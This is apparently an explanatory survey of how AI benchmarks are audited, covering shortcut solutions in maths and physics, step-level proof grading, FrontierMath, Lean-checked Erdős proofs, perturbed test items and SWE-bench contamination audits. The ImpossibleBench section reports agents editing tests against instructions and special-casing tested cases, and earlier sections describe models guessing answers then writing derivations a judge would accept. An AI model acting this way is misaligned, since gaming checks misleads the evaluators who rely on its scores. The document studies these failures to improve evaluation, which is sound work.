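The judge would flag a smaller share than the true rate $t$ only if $t$ is above about 30%. At a true rate of 10%, it would flag about 21%. The judge flagged 21.0% of GPT-5.5's correct answers. On these assumptions, the true rate would be about 9%, and the model's DAA would be nearly 44% instead of 38%.

But these error rates probably don't hold outside the labelled sample. A sample with many flagged solutions also has many false alarms. The judge flagged only 2.2% of all solutions to the easy problems, so it can't have wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones.

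The study's appendix has a better correction, which uses the share of flagged solutions that experts confirm as hacks and the share of unflagged solutions in which they find hacks. Both shares should stay about the same however many flagged solutions the sample contains. In physics, the early judge flagged about 13% of the solutions by the three strongest models on the panel's side of the study. The experts confirmed 53.6% of its flags and found hacks in 16.7% of the solutions it had not flagged, so the corrected rate is $0.536 \times 0.13 + 0.167 \times 0.87$, or about 22%. The corrected rates for mathematics and chemistry are also higher than the flagged rates.

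This supports the claim that hacks are undercounted among all solutions, both right and wrong. But the 22% depends heavily on the labels of single experts, since two thirds of it comes from solutions that the judge had passed. Ren and colleagues don't repeat the calculation for correct answers alone, the only ones that matter for DAA. The 38.0% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

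### Telling models to derive their answers

Ren and colleagues also tried to discourage shortcuts with an instruction. The strictest version told the model to name its method in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess. On a hard subset of mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share of problems answered correctly with a valid derivation fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Models declined to answer 27.3% of the problems. Ren and colleagues infer that much of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

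Of the 13.3 percentage points of accuracy lost, 6.0 came from answers whose derivations the judge had accepted, so the instruction removed almost as many valid answers as hacked ones. These figures come from the study's introduction and don't match its detailed results, which are more favorable to the instruction. In those results, accuracy in mathematics fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, but DAA fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%.

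A milder version may be more useful to an auditor. It told models that credit depended on reasoning from which the answer must follow, but allowed an exhaustive search where that was the intended method. Across the three subjects, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 12.6%, while accuracy fell from 41.5% to 39.8% and DAA stayed about the same (34.7% before and 35.1% after).

A fall in flagged solutions doesn't prove that the models stopped searching. The researchers based both the instruction and the judge on the same expert labels, so the instruction also shows a model what the judge is likely to flag. The model could still find the answer by trial and error, then write a derivation that the judge would accept.

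Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, looked for this kind of rationalization in small models. In one experiment, they gave a model the correct answer, presented as a Stanford professor's opinion. They counted its reasoning as a shortcut if it answered correctly with the hint and wrongly without it. Models that took the shortcut tended to be confident in their final answer from the early steps of their written reasoning, whereas in honest solutions confidence grew more gradually. For one small model on mathematics problems, this signal identified shortcuts with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o reading the text. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and a strong model might be confident early because the problem is easy.

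Mathematicians often guess a result and prove it afterwards, and a valid proof is no weaker because the result began as a guess. An auditor who wants to know whether an answer was established can therefore grade the written argument and ignore how the solver first found the answer.

### Grading every step

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IneqMath. International Mathematical Olympiad medallists wrote its 200 test problems, which resemble the exercise about $C$. About half ask for the best constant in an inequality, and the rest ask which of several relations holds between two expressions. One language model checks the final answer, and four more each check the solution for one type of fault: generalizing from a few examples, skipping a necessary step, using an approximation where the argument needs an exact value, or miscalculating.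 A solution must pass all five checks.

| Model | Correct final answer | Correct answer and no fault found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

Of these five models, o3 has the fewest correct answers but the most acceptable solutions, so which model looks best depends on the grader. The most common fault was a logical gap, which the judge found in an average of 85% of solutions across all the models tested.

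A model may know why a step holds but leave a gap by omitting the reason, so the low scores partly reflect terse writing rather than faulty reasoning, even though the instructions asked for rigorous steps. The four step judges also make mistakes, and their accuracy ranged from 71% to 96% on 80 solutions that people had labelled. Length limits also affected the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.0% in the main test, where answers could run to 10,000 tokens, but 43% on 40 of the problems in another experiment.

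All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning seems to be closing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which the gap widened as models grew, but finds in its own tests that the gap shrinks for the largest and best models.

Checking steps doesn't replace the audit for shortcuts, because a numerical search can reach the answer without a wrong step and a legitimate derivation may contain a harmless slip. Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on correct answers they had already classified. It passed 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53.0% of the sound ones.

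#### Who grades a proof?

Some benchmarks require a complete proof as the answer. Grading then becomes the main difficulty, because a single false claim can invalidate everything after it, even if each later step follows from the one before.

Language models can miss such a claim because the rest looks right. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a flawed proof that a human grader gave 2 points out of 7. A model given the full mark scheme awarded it 7 in all 16 attempts. A mark scheme describes the structure of a correct proof, such as defining a certain graph or applying a certain theorem, and this proof had the right structure. Without the mark scheme, the model had to follow the argument itself and graded more accurately. Cost is another obstacle. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that the smaller models considered as graders were inaccurate or biased in favour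 of certain models' proofs.

First Proof uses human graders. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. According to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), the mathematicians who created the questions graded the answers. For the second round, the organizers recruited 30 referees, who reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Referees can recognise a good idea in a flawed proof and ask for revisions, but people must repeat this work for each new system.

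### Answers that are hard to guess

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI, asks for short answers but tries to make them impossible to guess. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 exceptionally hard ones in Tier 4. A model submits a small Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. One public problem, as originally worded, had the answer 281,718,171,540, which nobody would guess by chance.

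A model is unlikely to guess a long numerical answer, but it can still reach one by guessing the right formula. Ren and colleagues describe a problem about the longest route that visits each of 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle and returns to its start. A model asserted, without proving it, that the length for $2m$ points is $2m^2 - 2m + 2$, checked this for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted $m = 519$. The result, 537,686, could easily be mistaken for the product of a full derivation.

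Epoch AI found the same weakness in FrontierMath in 2025, when 14 mathematicians read 29 solutions by o3-mini, now an old model. Thirteen of the solutions had the right answer, but in a substantial minority of those 13, the model had skipped some of the intended reasoning. In one, it made a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it.

Some FrontierMath problems are also much easier to guess than others. A mathematician who had contributed problems wrote, in a discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that this was because contributors differed in how seriously they took the requirement that answers be hard to guess. The post argues that problems with numerical answers tend to reward calculation over ideas, even when the people writing them try to avoid this. It cites o3-mini, which did well on FrontierMath but failed olympiad problems that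 require proofs. Leading models no longer show this gap.

The form of the answer seems to matter. In Ren and colleagues' study, the judge flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a physics benchmark with formulas as answers, and 42% on HLE's mathematics questions. They treat this difference only as suggestive, since the benchmarks differ in other ways. Their answer check makes guessing easier because it accepts any number within 5% of the key, so 979 passes when the answer is 981. That may be reasonable in physics, but in a counting problem it marks close but wrong answers as correct.

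FrontierMath allows some shortcuts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that models may search the web and look up papers. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, and *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's preliminary finding that a 2011 preprint had apparently let the model skip much of the work. If the benchmark is meant to measure research mathematics, finding the right paper is part of the skill. But readers would need to see that problem counted separately to judge whether the model could have produced the argument alone.

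When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the revised version, and a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), adds that by September 2026 models had solved every problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The tier can no longer separate the leading models. The score also doesn't show how many of the answers came with a proof, but better evidence on that is now available.

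### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program called its kernel verifies every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to grade work on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. For each one, a model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation.

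The grader compiles the submission in isolation, then runs the whole proof through the kernel again. It rejects proofs that substitute a similar but easier statement, redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, or assume anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Users still have to trust the kernel, the checking software and the translation of each conjecture into Lean. If a translation is wrong, a model can prove the translated statement without answering Erdős's question. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose the statements that best represented the problems and reviewed the 18 that a program had translated.

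With a budget of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets. One of these three results disproved a 1931 conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum.

A proof that passes this check fully answers the third of Ren and colleagues' questions, because it establishes the result. Their first two questions hardly arise, since an open problem has no intended derivation for a solver to bypass. A proof by massive calculation would settle the conjecture as well as an elegant one. Adamczewski and Bloom leave it to human experts to judge whether a proof contains a new idea, and they note that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method.

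Formal grading can also fail a model that finds a correct argument but runs out of budget before it can write it in Lean, especially if the argument uses standard results that Lean's library lacks. The scores may therefore substantially understate mathematical ability.

Benchmarks with known answers could use the same check. An item could ask for a Lean proof that 2 is the largest $C$ that works, instead of accepting 2 as the answer. The student who tried three pairs of numbers would fail, but the model that found the six primes would pass if it could write its calculation in Lean. Someone who wanted a particular argument from number theory would still have to read the proof.

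## Changing the items to separate skill from memory

A formal proof check shows that a solution is correct, but not whether the model worked it out or remembered it from training. An auditor who can't see the training data can look for signs of memorization by changing the items and running the model again. A model that works out its answers should score about the same after an irrelevant change, such as renaming a character. It should give a different answer when the change alters the question's meaning, as in the contrast set for multiple-choice questions.

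### One word problem in four versions

In an invented problem, Mara buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives her brother 5 pencils. The solver must work out how many she has left, which is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19. The table shows what three faulty solvers would answer when the problem changes.

| Version | Right answer | Solver repeats the old answer | Solver repeats the old calculation | Solver uses every number |
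|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| New numbers: 7 boxes of 8, and 9 pencils given away | 47 | 19 | 47 | 47 |
| Added sentence: 3 of the pencils are shorter than the rest | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| Changed condition: she gives away 5 pencils from each box | 4 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Changing the numbers exposes only the solver that remembers the answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence exposes only the one that uses every number it finds. Changing a condition exposes all three solvers, but it also makes the problem slightly harder, so a wrong answer could come from an ordinary mistake.

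### Altered mathematics problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made changes like these to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of its test problems into templates in which the names and numbers could vary, with conditions that keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions from each template, which gave 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

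Scores varied across the sets of altered problems. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues read as a possible sign of contamination.

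Luck alone could produce the spread. A model that gets each problem right with probability 0.8 has a standard error of 4 points on 100 problems, and the best and worst of 50 such scores typically lie about 4.5 standard errors apart, or 18 points. Real problems differ in difficulty, which lowers that figure somewhat, but the observed gaps are also smaller than 18 points. The spread does show that the models didn't solve every template reliably, but a pupil who makes occasional slips would show the same pattern.

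The high scores on the original problems are better evidence of contamination, but weaker than they look. Many were more than one standard deviation above the average for the altered sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues call very unlikely, but for a single model this happens by chance about one time in six. The high scores of 21 out of 25 models are also not independent confirmations, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems were slightly easier than their variants, most models would do better on them without having seen them. The researchers kept the new numbers close to the original ranges and checked that the models could still handle the arithmetic, so contamination remains a reasonable explanation for some models. For others, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

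They also made problems longer by adding relevant clauses, and scores fell. Any solver that sometimes makes mistakes would do worse on longer problems. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it solves 92% of four-step problems and 85% of eight-step ones.

A variant called GSM-NoOp adds a clause to each problem that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Scores fell by up to 65%, too much to be luck, and showing the models worked examples with similar distractions didn't fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and couldn't reason logically.

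That conclusion is too broad. Nearly every number in a school word problem is needed for the answer, so a solver may take an extra one as a clue to what the author meant. Some additions also make the question ambiguous. For example, if three of Mara's pencils are broken, it is unclear whether to count them among those she has left. Testing people on the same altered problems would show how much of the drop comes from such readings.

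The conclusion also doesn't describe current models. GPT-6 Astra has settled five open Erdős conjectures with proofs that Lean accepted, and these had no published solutions to remember. The proofs are much stronger evidence of reasoning than a steady score on grade-school problems, although they don't rule out that an irrelevant sentence could still mislead a model.

*MATH-Perturb*, which Kaixuan Huang and colleagues published in 2025, made it easier to tell whether a model had remembered a method or an answer. They wrote two slightly edited versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The original method still worked on one version but failed on the other. On the problems that needed a new method, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for o1-mini and about 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both of which are now old models. Some models applied the familiar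 method without checking whether it still worked. But the new method may also be harder, so memory doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

In coding, an auditor can change the tests so that no honest solution passes. *ImpossibleBench* does this with items from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter, self-contained programming problems. A language model alters the tests by either changing one expected result to a wrong value or adding a check that contradicts an existing one. The agent is told that the written specification takes priority, that it must not modify the tests, and that it should stop and report any contradiction it notices. The right score is therefore zero, and any pass shows that the agent didn't follow the stated task.

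GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench items that had one wrong expected value, but only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench items. When the SWE-bench items had contradictory checks instead, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The eight models tested generally passed far more of the impossible items in SWE-bench than in LiveCodeBench. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed impossible items less often than the older Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models improved less. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that handled the tested cases specially.

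The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On LiveCodeBench items with contradictory checks, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% under looser wording and 1% under the strictest, while o3's was 33% under the strictest. On SWE-bench, looser wording raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%. The wording had no significant effect on scores for the original, solvable items, so those scores did not reveal the difference.

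A pass is easiest to interpret when the checks contradict each other, because no consistent program can satisfy both. It is harder to interpret when a SWE-bench test contains a single wrong value, because an agent might take that value for an unstated requirement, like the exact warning in the scikit-learn item. The researchers removed altered SWE-bench items that the gold patch or an empty patch could pass, but this doesn't show that the issue text rules out the new value.

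These rates don't estimate how many ordinary SWE-bench passes are false, because the agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts with feedback. SWE-bench hides its tests. When the researchers also hid the tests, passes on the impossible items fell to almost zero.

### Disguising a codebase

Contamination is harder to detect in SWE-bench than in a word problem, since a model may know the repair, the codebase or both. OpenAI had already found that leading models could reproduce some gold patches. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first measured how much other models could recall. They gave each model an item's identifier and a little of the issue, then revealed more in rounds. Human experts judged whether the model produced details it hadn't yet been shown. Every model did so for more than 65% of the items in SWE-bench Verified, and for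 more than 18% it recalled specific code from the patch or details of the tests. The 65% figure includes naming the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well could sometimes infer from a few words of the issue.

They then disguised the codebases in four ways. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's own files, functions and classes, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code around the fault without changing its behaviour. The renaming uses a translation layer, so the agent sees and types the new names while its commands run on the original project. The researchers ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the fault remained and everything else still worked. They limited these two changes to the files or code that the gold patch touches.

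The table shows the percentage of items that each model resolved. The results for altered items are averages over three different disguises.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Definitions reordered | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
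| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

Gemini's drop isn't comparable with the others, because it ran only on the 300 items with the strongest signs of recall.

The new names caused most of the drop in performance, and rewording the issue caused almost none. Agents also took more actions on the disguised projects. For GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, more than 80% of the extra actions went into navigating the project rather than editing or testing. In one Django item, an agent took 37 actions on the original code and 217 on the disguised version, but submitted the same patch both times.

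Chen and colleagues conclude that the scores depend partly on memorized surface features of the projects. But names also carry meaning. In the paper's example, Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. A programmer who had never seen Django could guess that a `QuerySet` has something to do with database queries, but would learn nothing useful from `LedgerSuite`. Renaming may therefore make the work harder even for a solver with no memory of the project.

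To test this, they disguised 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation only weakly. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. The same proportional loss here would be four or five issues, a difference small enough that chance could have masked it. They tested only this model on the newer issues.

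Knowing a codebase is also different from remembering a particular repair. A programmer who has used Django for years will find a fault in it faster than a newcomer, and an employer would count that as skill. The drop matters more for predicting how well a model will work on a company's private code.

### Fixes that survived until the cutoff

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, sorted unchanged items by whether the fix was probably in the model's training data. They reasoned that model developers train on recent copies of public projects, so a model trained on a project has seen a fix that was merged years ago and was still in the code when training data collection ended. The model may not have seen the fix if the project had removed or thoroughly rewritten that code by then.

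The first step tests whether the project was in the training data. The model receives the beginning of a piece of code and has to produce a particular word that comes later. The researchers choose words that recur in the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. If a model that never saw the project would succeed with probability $P_0$, the chance of at least $k$ successes in $n$ independent attempts is

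$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^i (1-P_0)^{n-i}.$$

With $P_0 = 0.1$ and 50 attempts, such a model would succeed about five times on average, and would succeed ten or more times in about 2.5% of cases. The actual procedure also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words. In the second step, a program searches for the fix in the last version of the project before the training cutoff. It compares the code and, if the comparison is inconclusive, runs the item's tests.

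On three open models with known training data, the method identified 97.9% of the SWE-bench Verified items whose fixes had been in that data, and wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the others. When Wu and colleagues applied it to commercial models, it classified every model as trained on all the projects in the benchmark. For these models, the division into seen and unseen fixes therefore depends entirely on the second step, which does not query the model.

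Scores were lower on the unseen fixes, but these also tended to be harder. For Claude 4, for example, the unseen group contained 25 of the 42 fixes estimated to take one to four hours, but only 57 of the 194 estimated to take under 15 minutes. The last column below, calculated from Wu and colleagues' counts, adjusts for this. It shows the score each model would get on the unseen fixes if it solved the same share of each time band as it did across the whole benchmark.

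| Model, with its best-scoring agent | All 500 items | Unseen fixes | Expected on unseen fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% | 44.1% |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| Claude 4 (2025) | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 68.7% |

Difficulty accounts for around half of the drop for Claude 4, but less than a quarter for GPT-4o. The standard error for the 2025 models is about 3 points, so chance could explain much of the rest of their drop.

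Wu and colleagues emphasize that the relative drop in score shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed in 2025. GPT-5, which came out later than Doubao-Seed, lost 10.3%. Relative drops also exaggerate the improvement, because GPT-4's original score was so low. In percentage points, its score fell by 9.5 and GPT-5's by 7.4. After the adjustment for difficulty, the gaps for the 2025 models are still clearly smaller than GPT-4o's, so the trend is probably real.

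They also found that, on repairs estimated to take one to four hours, the top ten systems all scored at least 20% lower when only unseen repairs were counted. But only 25 of the 42 repairs in that band are unseen. Doubao-Seed solved 19 of the 42 and 9 of the 25, and solving two more of the 25 would have almost eliminated its drop. The other systems were tested on nearly the same few repairs, so their drops add little evidence.

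The label "unseen" may also be wrong for some items. A model that trained on a project's full history would have seen the fix even if someone later replaced it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. In such cases, they recommend excluding every item from any project in the training data, which would leave no items to test in SWE-bench Verified.

#### What hints and single-file fixes contribute

Wu and colleagues also found that all ten top systems solved the same 61 unseen fixes and failed the same 25. Of the 61 solved, 49 changed a single file, 35 had an issue that described a specific case triggering the bug, and 21 had an issue that included a suggested solution. In one Flask issue, for instance, the reporter asked for a `ValueError` when someone leaves a name empty, and the gold patch adds it. None of the 25 failed items had such a hint, and 15 needed changes in several files.

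Hints and small repairs are therefore associated with success even when the model probably hasn't seen the fix. The comparison can't separate their effects, since issues with hints may also be simpler in other ways. But removing contaminated items wouldn't make the score a measure of diagnosis, because about a third of the issues with unseen fixes that every system solved included a suggestion.

Memory is also not always enough to solve an item. All ten systems failed 30 items whose fixes they had probably seen. They didn't find the right place in the code in 16 of these, and they made only part of the repair in another eight.

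### When tests written for people don't suit models

An auditor can also keep the concept and change what the model has to do with it. Someone who understands what a haiku is should be able to define one, recognise one and write one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write it wrongly, so asking for either a definition or a haiku reveals the mistake.

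They write an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels each example valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

No person who misunderstands the concept can answer all the keystone questions correctly, but a model might if it misunderstands concepts in ways that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin's fake villages. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't follow it, and then recognises the mistake.

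They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When they had to decide whether something was an example, their reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, so they were wrong about 28% of the time.

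The best objection is that a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study measured no human error rate. By Mancoridis and colleagues' own definition, one such student is enough to disqualify the keystone. The results then show a gap between defining and applying, but not that the gap is peculiar to models. The post's author still doubts that people would make as many mistakes. (The post understates two of the rates by halving all three, although the study had doubled only the one for recognising examples.)

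*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem with comparisons between people and models. Researchers may give people instructions and practice but test models without either, or hold models to standards that people wouldn't meet.

Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time on each question would get all ten right only about 35% of the time, so occasional errors can look like misunderstanding on this test.

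In a second experiment, a model wrote and answered its own questions, then graded the answers. Its grades were wrong or inconsistent in about 31% of cases, which the researchers treat as a lower bound on misunderstanding. In one example, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. Claude may have miscounted the generations rather than misunderstood what a cousin is, so the figure isn't really a lower bound.

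The argument about exams is sound even if the measurements are weak. A test that is valid for people needs separate evidence that it measures the same understanding in models. The study tested models of GPT-4o's generation, so its error rates are poor evidence of how current models perform.

### How the procedure can create the result

Even a well-designed change to an item can give a false result if the software handles it badly. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded what went wrong when they altered items in five safety benchmarks and ran two small models on them. The same mistakes could occur in coding and mathematics benchmarks, which the study doesn't cover.

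In one case, researchers changed the labels on multiple-choice options, but the scoring program built its own prompt and ignored the new labels. On two benchmarks, every supposedly altered item therefore reached the models unchanged, which would have made them look perfectly stable. A check of a different part of the program suggested that almost all the changes had worked.

In another, a script that extracted answers from the model's text could read only 44% of them and marked the rest wrong. If a change in format led the model to phrase its answers differently, the score could change even if the answers didn't. For example, a script that looks for digits would mark "Mara has nineteen left" wrong.

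Li and colleagues introduced a new error while correcting another. They switched to a scoring method that looked for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither word was there, so the program gave the same default answer whatever the change. They noticed the problem only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

Stability isn't always a good sign, either. None of one model's answers changed when the researchers swapped the social groups mentioned in a test of bias. A fair model would behave this way, but so would one that always picked the first option, and this model had scored 34% on questions with three options, about what guessing would achieve.

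The size of the error bar also depends on the analysis. An altered item and its original form a pair, and the pairs that give the same result both times contribute nothing to the difference. If a model solves $b$ of $n$ items only in their original form and $c$ only after the change, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose a model's score falls from 46.8% to 35.6% when 500 items are changed, because it fails 80 items it had solved and solves 24 it had failed. Comparing each item with its changed version gives the drop a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give 3.1 points, which could hide a smaller real drop. Publishing the result for each pair lets readers calculate the standard error and check items where the change may have accidentally made the question harder or unclear.

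## Auditing a whole suite item by item

Most faults in a benchmark affect single items, such as a test that requires a function name the instructions never mention, a mistake in an answer key, or a task that needs a missing file. A classifier or a null agent will miss most of these, so the auditor has to check each item's instructions, reference solution and grader against each other. Auditing a suite of several hundred tasks this way used to be very expensive. Language models have made it much cheaper, and in 2026 several groups published audits of whole suites.

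### The procedure

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the most thorough of these audits, which examined SWE-Bench Pro in four stages.

1. A language model screens every item. It reads the instructions, the tests and models' recorded attempts, and flags anything suspicious. False alarms do little harm here, because the later stages can remove them, but nobody will look again at a flaw that the screening misses.
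2. An agent investigates each flagged item inside the task's own repository, where it can run the tests and read the surrounding code. OpenAI repeated this several times per item, and then a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the decision.
3. Several experts judge the same items independently. OpenAI used five software engineers for each, after training them on the categories of flaw. They formed an opinion from the instructions, the tests and the gold patch before they saw any analysis by a model, which might have swayed them.
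4. Disagreements and doubtful cases go to a further review.

The investigation matters because instructions that seem incomplete may be clear to anyone who has read the code. Suppose the tests for the `median` item call a helper function that the complaint never mentions. If every other function in the library has a helper whose name follows the same pattern, a careful programmer would have written this one too, but if there is no such pattern, the item is broken.

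The reviewers also need a common standard for what counts as broken. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, suggest imagining five experienced developers who receive the instructions but not the tests. The flaw is major if no amount of expertise would tell them what the tests require. It is minor if they could work out the requirements with some effort, though some would choose another reasonable reading and fail. A task that is clear but very hard has no flaw.

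### SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
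|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular solution | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

An item from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, illustrates the most common flaw. In the issue, a user asks for diagrams generated from code to show the types declared in it. The programmer who added this feature wrote a new function called `get_annotation` to do part of the work, and the tests import that function by name. The issue doesn't mention the function, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error before any test can run.

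One item from sympy is based on a change that fixed three separate faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The item's text describes only one of them, a missing root of zero, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 tended to fail. The study did not audit the other 362, so at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark's tasks are flawed, assuming the reviewers were right. Even that minimum is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Like Epoch AI's sample of unsolved items, this selection would have left out most tasks whose tests accept almost anything.

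All 500 tasks had already passed a human review in 2024, for which OpenAI accepted only developers who had passed a test based on 50 carefully labelled items. The reviewers removed 68.3% of the items they screened but missed at least 82 flawed ones. Model failures gave them little help in finding flaws, because GPT-4o resolved only a third of the final set and a failure could easily mean that the task was hard. By 2026, it was unusual for a strong model to keep failing a task, so such tasks deserved a second look.

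### How an unstated requirement rewards memory

Tests with unstated requirements can favour a model that has memorised the fix. In one Django item, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. An equally skilled solver who had never seen Django's later release notes would have to guess the name.

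OpenAI became suspicious partly because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. The best published score had risen 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so differences in what models had memorized could be as large as the progress being measured. However, OpenAI quotes the model's reasoning for just one of the 31 tasks. In some of the others, the model may have guessed correctly, or the task may have been easier than the auditors thought.

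To test for memory more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the gold patch and the tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. When a reply seemed to show strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

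All three models reproduced material from some tasks, but OpenAI's published examples vary in strength. In the most convincing one, Gemini received only the identifier of a Django task and responded with the bug, the file and the corrected pattern for valid usernames.

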